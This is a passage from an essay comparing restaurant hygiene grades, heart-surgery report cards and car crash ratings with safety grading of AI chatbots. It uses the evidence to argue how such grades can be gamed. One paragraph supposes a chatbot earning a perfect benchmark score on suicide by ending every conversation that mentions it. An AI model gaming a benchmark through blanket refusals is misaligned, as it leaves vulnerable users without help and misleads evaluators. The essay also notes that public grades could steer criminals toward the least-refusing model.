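The hospital finding became the best-known evidence that a simple public grade can protect people. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide went on to adopt restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues collected more years of hospital records, along with illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law, and found that a large salmonella outbreak, traced mainly to eggs, had hit Southern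 California a few years before the cards. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced its cards, reported salmonella cases fell by 20 percent there and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

They also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if those had introduced cards in 1998, and it detected about the same "effect". Part of the trouble was the statistical model. It used admissions for other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to remove any general trend in hospital use. These are the changes in the average logarithm of admissions after the cards arrived:

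| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The effect of the cards should be the difference between the two places in food-borne illness, minus their difference in other digestive illness:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

So the cards made practically no difference. But the original model gave the comparison area a single trend for both kinds of illness, which here is the average of −0.19 and +0.09, or −0.05. The calculation becomes

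(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27

which looks like a fall of about 24 percent. The flaw did less damage in the original study, which used the whole of the rest of California. With that comparison and the corrected model, Ho and colleagues still found about 18 percent fewer admissions. The estimate was about half as large, and no longer statistically significant, once they included campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

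In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a fall relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. An explanation based on spillovers would also have to account for salmonella falling twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles.

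The corrected estimate, with Southern California as the comparison, is still imprecise: 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, consistent with anything from an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise. The cards may have helped, but the hospital records don't show it. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the best reading is that diners responded to the grades and restaurants raised their scores, while the effect on health is unknown.

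Later work suggests that diners respond more when the result is hard to miss. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. But the grades still have to be sound, and *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found faults in how grading systems were designed and run.

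### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Hospitals responded to public grades in a harmful way. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of rate that November. The adjustment could use only what was in the records, so a surgeon who saw that a patient was frailer than the records suggested had a reason to decline the operation.

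*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records of elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme. It covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients, as well as patients who had bypass surgery. Ambulances normally take heart attack patients to hospital whatever the surgeons there would prefer, so hospitals could not change the make-up of the heart attack group by turning people away.

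The study measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. After the report cards, this cost fell by 4 to 5 percent among bypass patients relative to other states but did not fall among heart attack patients, so surgeons were operating on healthier people. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent, and the increase was entirely among the less ill.

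Sicker patients did worse under the report cards. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.1 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.4 points from a base of 5.5 percent. One benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years. They did not measure long-run effects, which could be better if weak surgeons improved or stopped operating.

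Earlier studies had looked only at people who had the operation and found that fewer of them died. Dranove and colleagues did the same and found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this fall to which patients were chosen for the operation.

An AI company can improve its score by turning away difficult users, which a carmaker can't do because every car is tested with the same dummies. AILuminate counts only harmful responses, so a chatbot could earn a perfect score on suicide by ending every conversation that mentions it. The people most in need of help would then get none from it. Checking whether a chatbot refers a teenager to someone who can help, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does, removes some of that incentive. A fuller check would follow everyone who tried to use the product, including those it refused.

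Leslie gave a related warning about grading health insurers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). One customer wants the cheapest provider and another wants the best care at any price, so a single grade wouldn't mean the same to both. Insurers might also chase the grade even if its criteria weren't the best ones for them. Chatbots resemble health insurers more than restaurants in this respect, because a novelist and the parent of a 13-year-old may reasonably want different things from the same model.

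### Car buyers and chatbot users

The evidence that car buyers act on ratings is weaker than the evidence that carmakers do. The 450,000 television viewers who asked for *The Car Book* were curious about safety, but their requests don't show that they bought different cars. The carmakers that redesigned 97 vehicles for the small overlap test evidently expected the ratings to matter. That expectation may be enough to make ratings effective, since a manufacturer that fears losing sales will act even if few customers would have left.

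A study like Jin and Leslie's could be done for cars by comparing how a model's sales change after a new rating with how sales change for models not yet tested. The timing of the ratings would have to be close to random, as it was for restaurant inspections. This condition is hard to meet because testers often pick models soon after a redesign, when sales are changing anyway.

Nobody appears to have published evidence that an AI safety grade changed which chatbot people use. Common Sense Media says its platforms have 150 million monthly users, so it can reach parents, but parents often don't choose the chatbot. Reed told Hendrix that young people are well ahead of their parents with AI. A teenager can open a free account in a minute without seeing a warning on a website for parents. In the restaurant case, by contrast, diners themselves saw the card at the door.

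A chatbot company could lose users sooner after a bad grade than a carmaker would, because a family may keep a car for ten years but can change chatbots in an afternoon. AI companies could measure this with their own data by comparing sign-ups and cancellations before and after a rating, in places where it got heavy news coverage and places where it got little.

### Harm to strangers

Car buyers have a selfish reason to look at crash ratings, since the stars show how well a car would protect them and their passengers. They have much less reason to pay for the safety of people outside the car. Suppose a softer bonnet adds $40 to the price of a car and saves one pedestrian for every 100,000 cars sold. That works out at $4 million per life saved, well within what US regulators consider worth spending, since they commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. But almost all of the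 benefit goes to people other than the buyer who pays the $40.

A buyer who chooses a heavier car for protection may even be paying to make strangers less safe.

Until 2025, Euro NCAP's minimum scores included one for vulnerable road users, so a carmaker couldn't get five stars for protecting a car's occupants without also protecting pedestrians. European law has also required some pedestrian protection since 2005, so safer bonnets aren't entirely due to Euro NCAP. In the American ratings, the pedestrian result doesn't affect the stars, so it matters only to buyers who care about pedestrian safety for its own sake.

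Chatbot benchmarks have the same problem to a greater degree, because a household that paid extra for a chatbot with a better AILuminate grade would mostly be protecting other people. Nine of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories are mainly about harm to others, including violent crime, defamation, breaches of privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Only the categories for suicide and self-harm and for bad specialist advice clearly involve danger to the user, while sexual content could harm either the user or others.

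The people exposed to the gravest harms may have no dealings with the company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If someone used such a model to attack a hospital, the patients would have had no say in the choice of model. FLI's reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't break the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

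For harms of this kind, a public grade could help criminals, who might well use it to find the model that refuses least. Crash ratings don't carry a similar risk, because car buyers have no reason to seek out a low rating. Testers could publish a broad grade and send the details of each weakness only to the developer and the authorities. A criminal could still use the broad grade to decide which model to try first, though many could learn which models refuse least by trying a few themselves.

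Ratings of products for children avoid most of these difficulties, because parents care about their child's safety almost as much as their own. The Youth AI Safety Institute's task therefore resembles NCAP's more than FLI's does. For the same reason, success with children's chatbots wouldn't show that consumer ratings can deal with cyberattacks or weapons.

### Insurers, large buyers and the law

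Insurers could make companies take account of some of the harm they cause to strangers. If a driver injures a pedestrian, the driver's insurer usually has to pay, so insurers have a financial reason to care about people who never bought the car. An AI developer's insurer would be in the same position if courts held the developer responsible. FLI reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, and Duffy reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable this year for harming a young woman with their social media platforms. Verdicts against AI companies would make harm a cost that insurers could try to predict.

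An insurer that covers AI developers against liability would want to know which products are likely to cause claims, and could charge less for well-graded ones. But it would need evidence that the grades predict losses, and no such evidence exists for AI. Insurers also prefer independent risks. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, while a faulty update to one model could cause trouble for thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer might therefore refuse cover or cap it, which gives a developer less reason to improve than a discount for good grades would. And if a court blames only the criminal who misused a model, the developer's insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to care how safe the model is.

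Large buyers have more power than households and have the time to read a long report. A school district that chooses a chatbot decides for thousands of pupils, and it could refuse any product with an Unacceptable rating or ask the developer to fix particular failures first. Parents and voters would hold the district accountable for the pupils' safety.

But a powerful customer may want fewer safeguards. According to FLI, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A consumer rating would not have helped the people Anthropic's limits were meant to protect, because the buyer already knew about the limits and objected to them.

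Law doesn't depend on buyers' choices, so it is best suited to dealing with harm to strangers. For the latest index, FLI gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as background, but didn't use the laws as grading criteria. The Illinois law's audit requirement comes closest to outside testing, because an auditor can look at records that a company would never send to a campaign group. But an audit is more like a minimum standard than a rating, so it wouldn't help a school choose between companies that all passed. If the companies select and pay their auditors, the auditors will also face the same pressure as any grader paid by those it grades.

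Governments can also act without a public grade. FLI notes that in June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security. Such an order takes effect far sooner than consumer pressure would. But the officials behind it may know only what the company tells them about the model, and other developers get no published score to beat.

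Los Angeles County took a lighter legal approach, letting restaurants with a C stay open but making them display the grade. An A raised revenue more when display was mandatory than when it was optional. US law requires star ratings on new cars' price stickers, and a legislature could similarly require chatbot companies to show an outside grade on the sign-up page, where both teenagers and parents would see it. This would help most with harms to users. To protect other people, lawmakers could copy Euro NCAP's minimum scores and let a company display a good overall grade only if its product also did well on crime, privacy and weapons.
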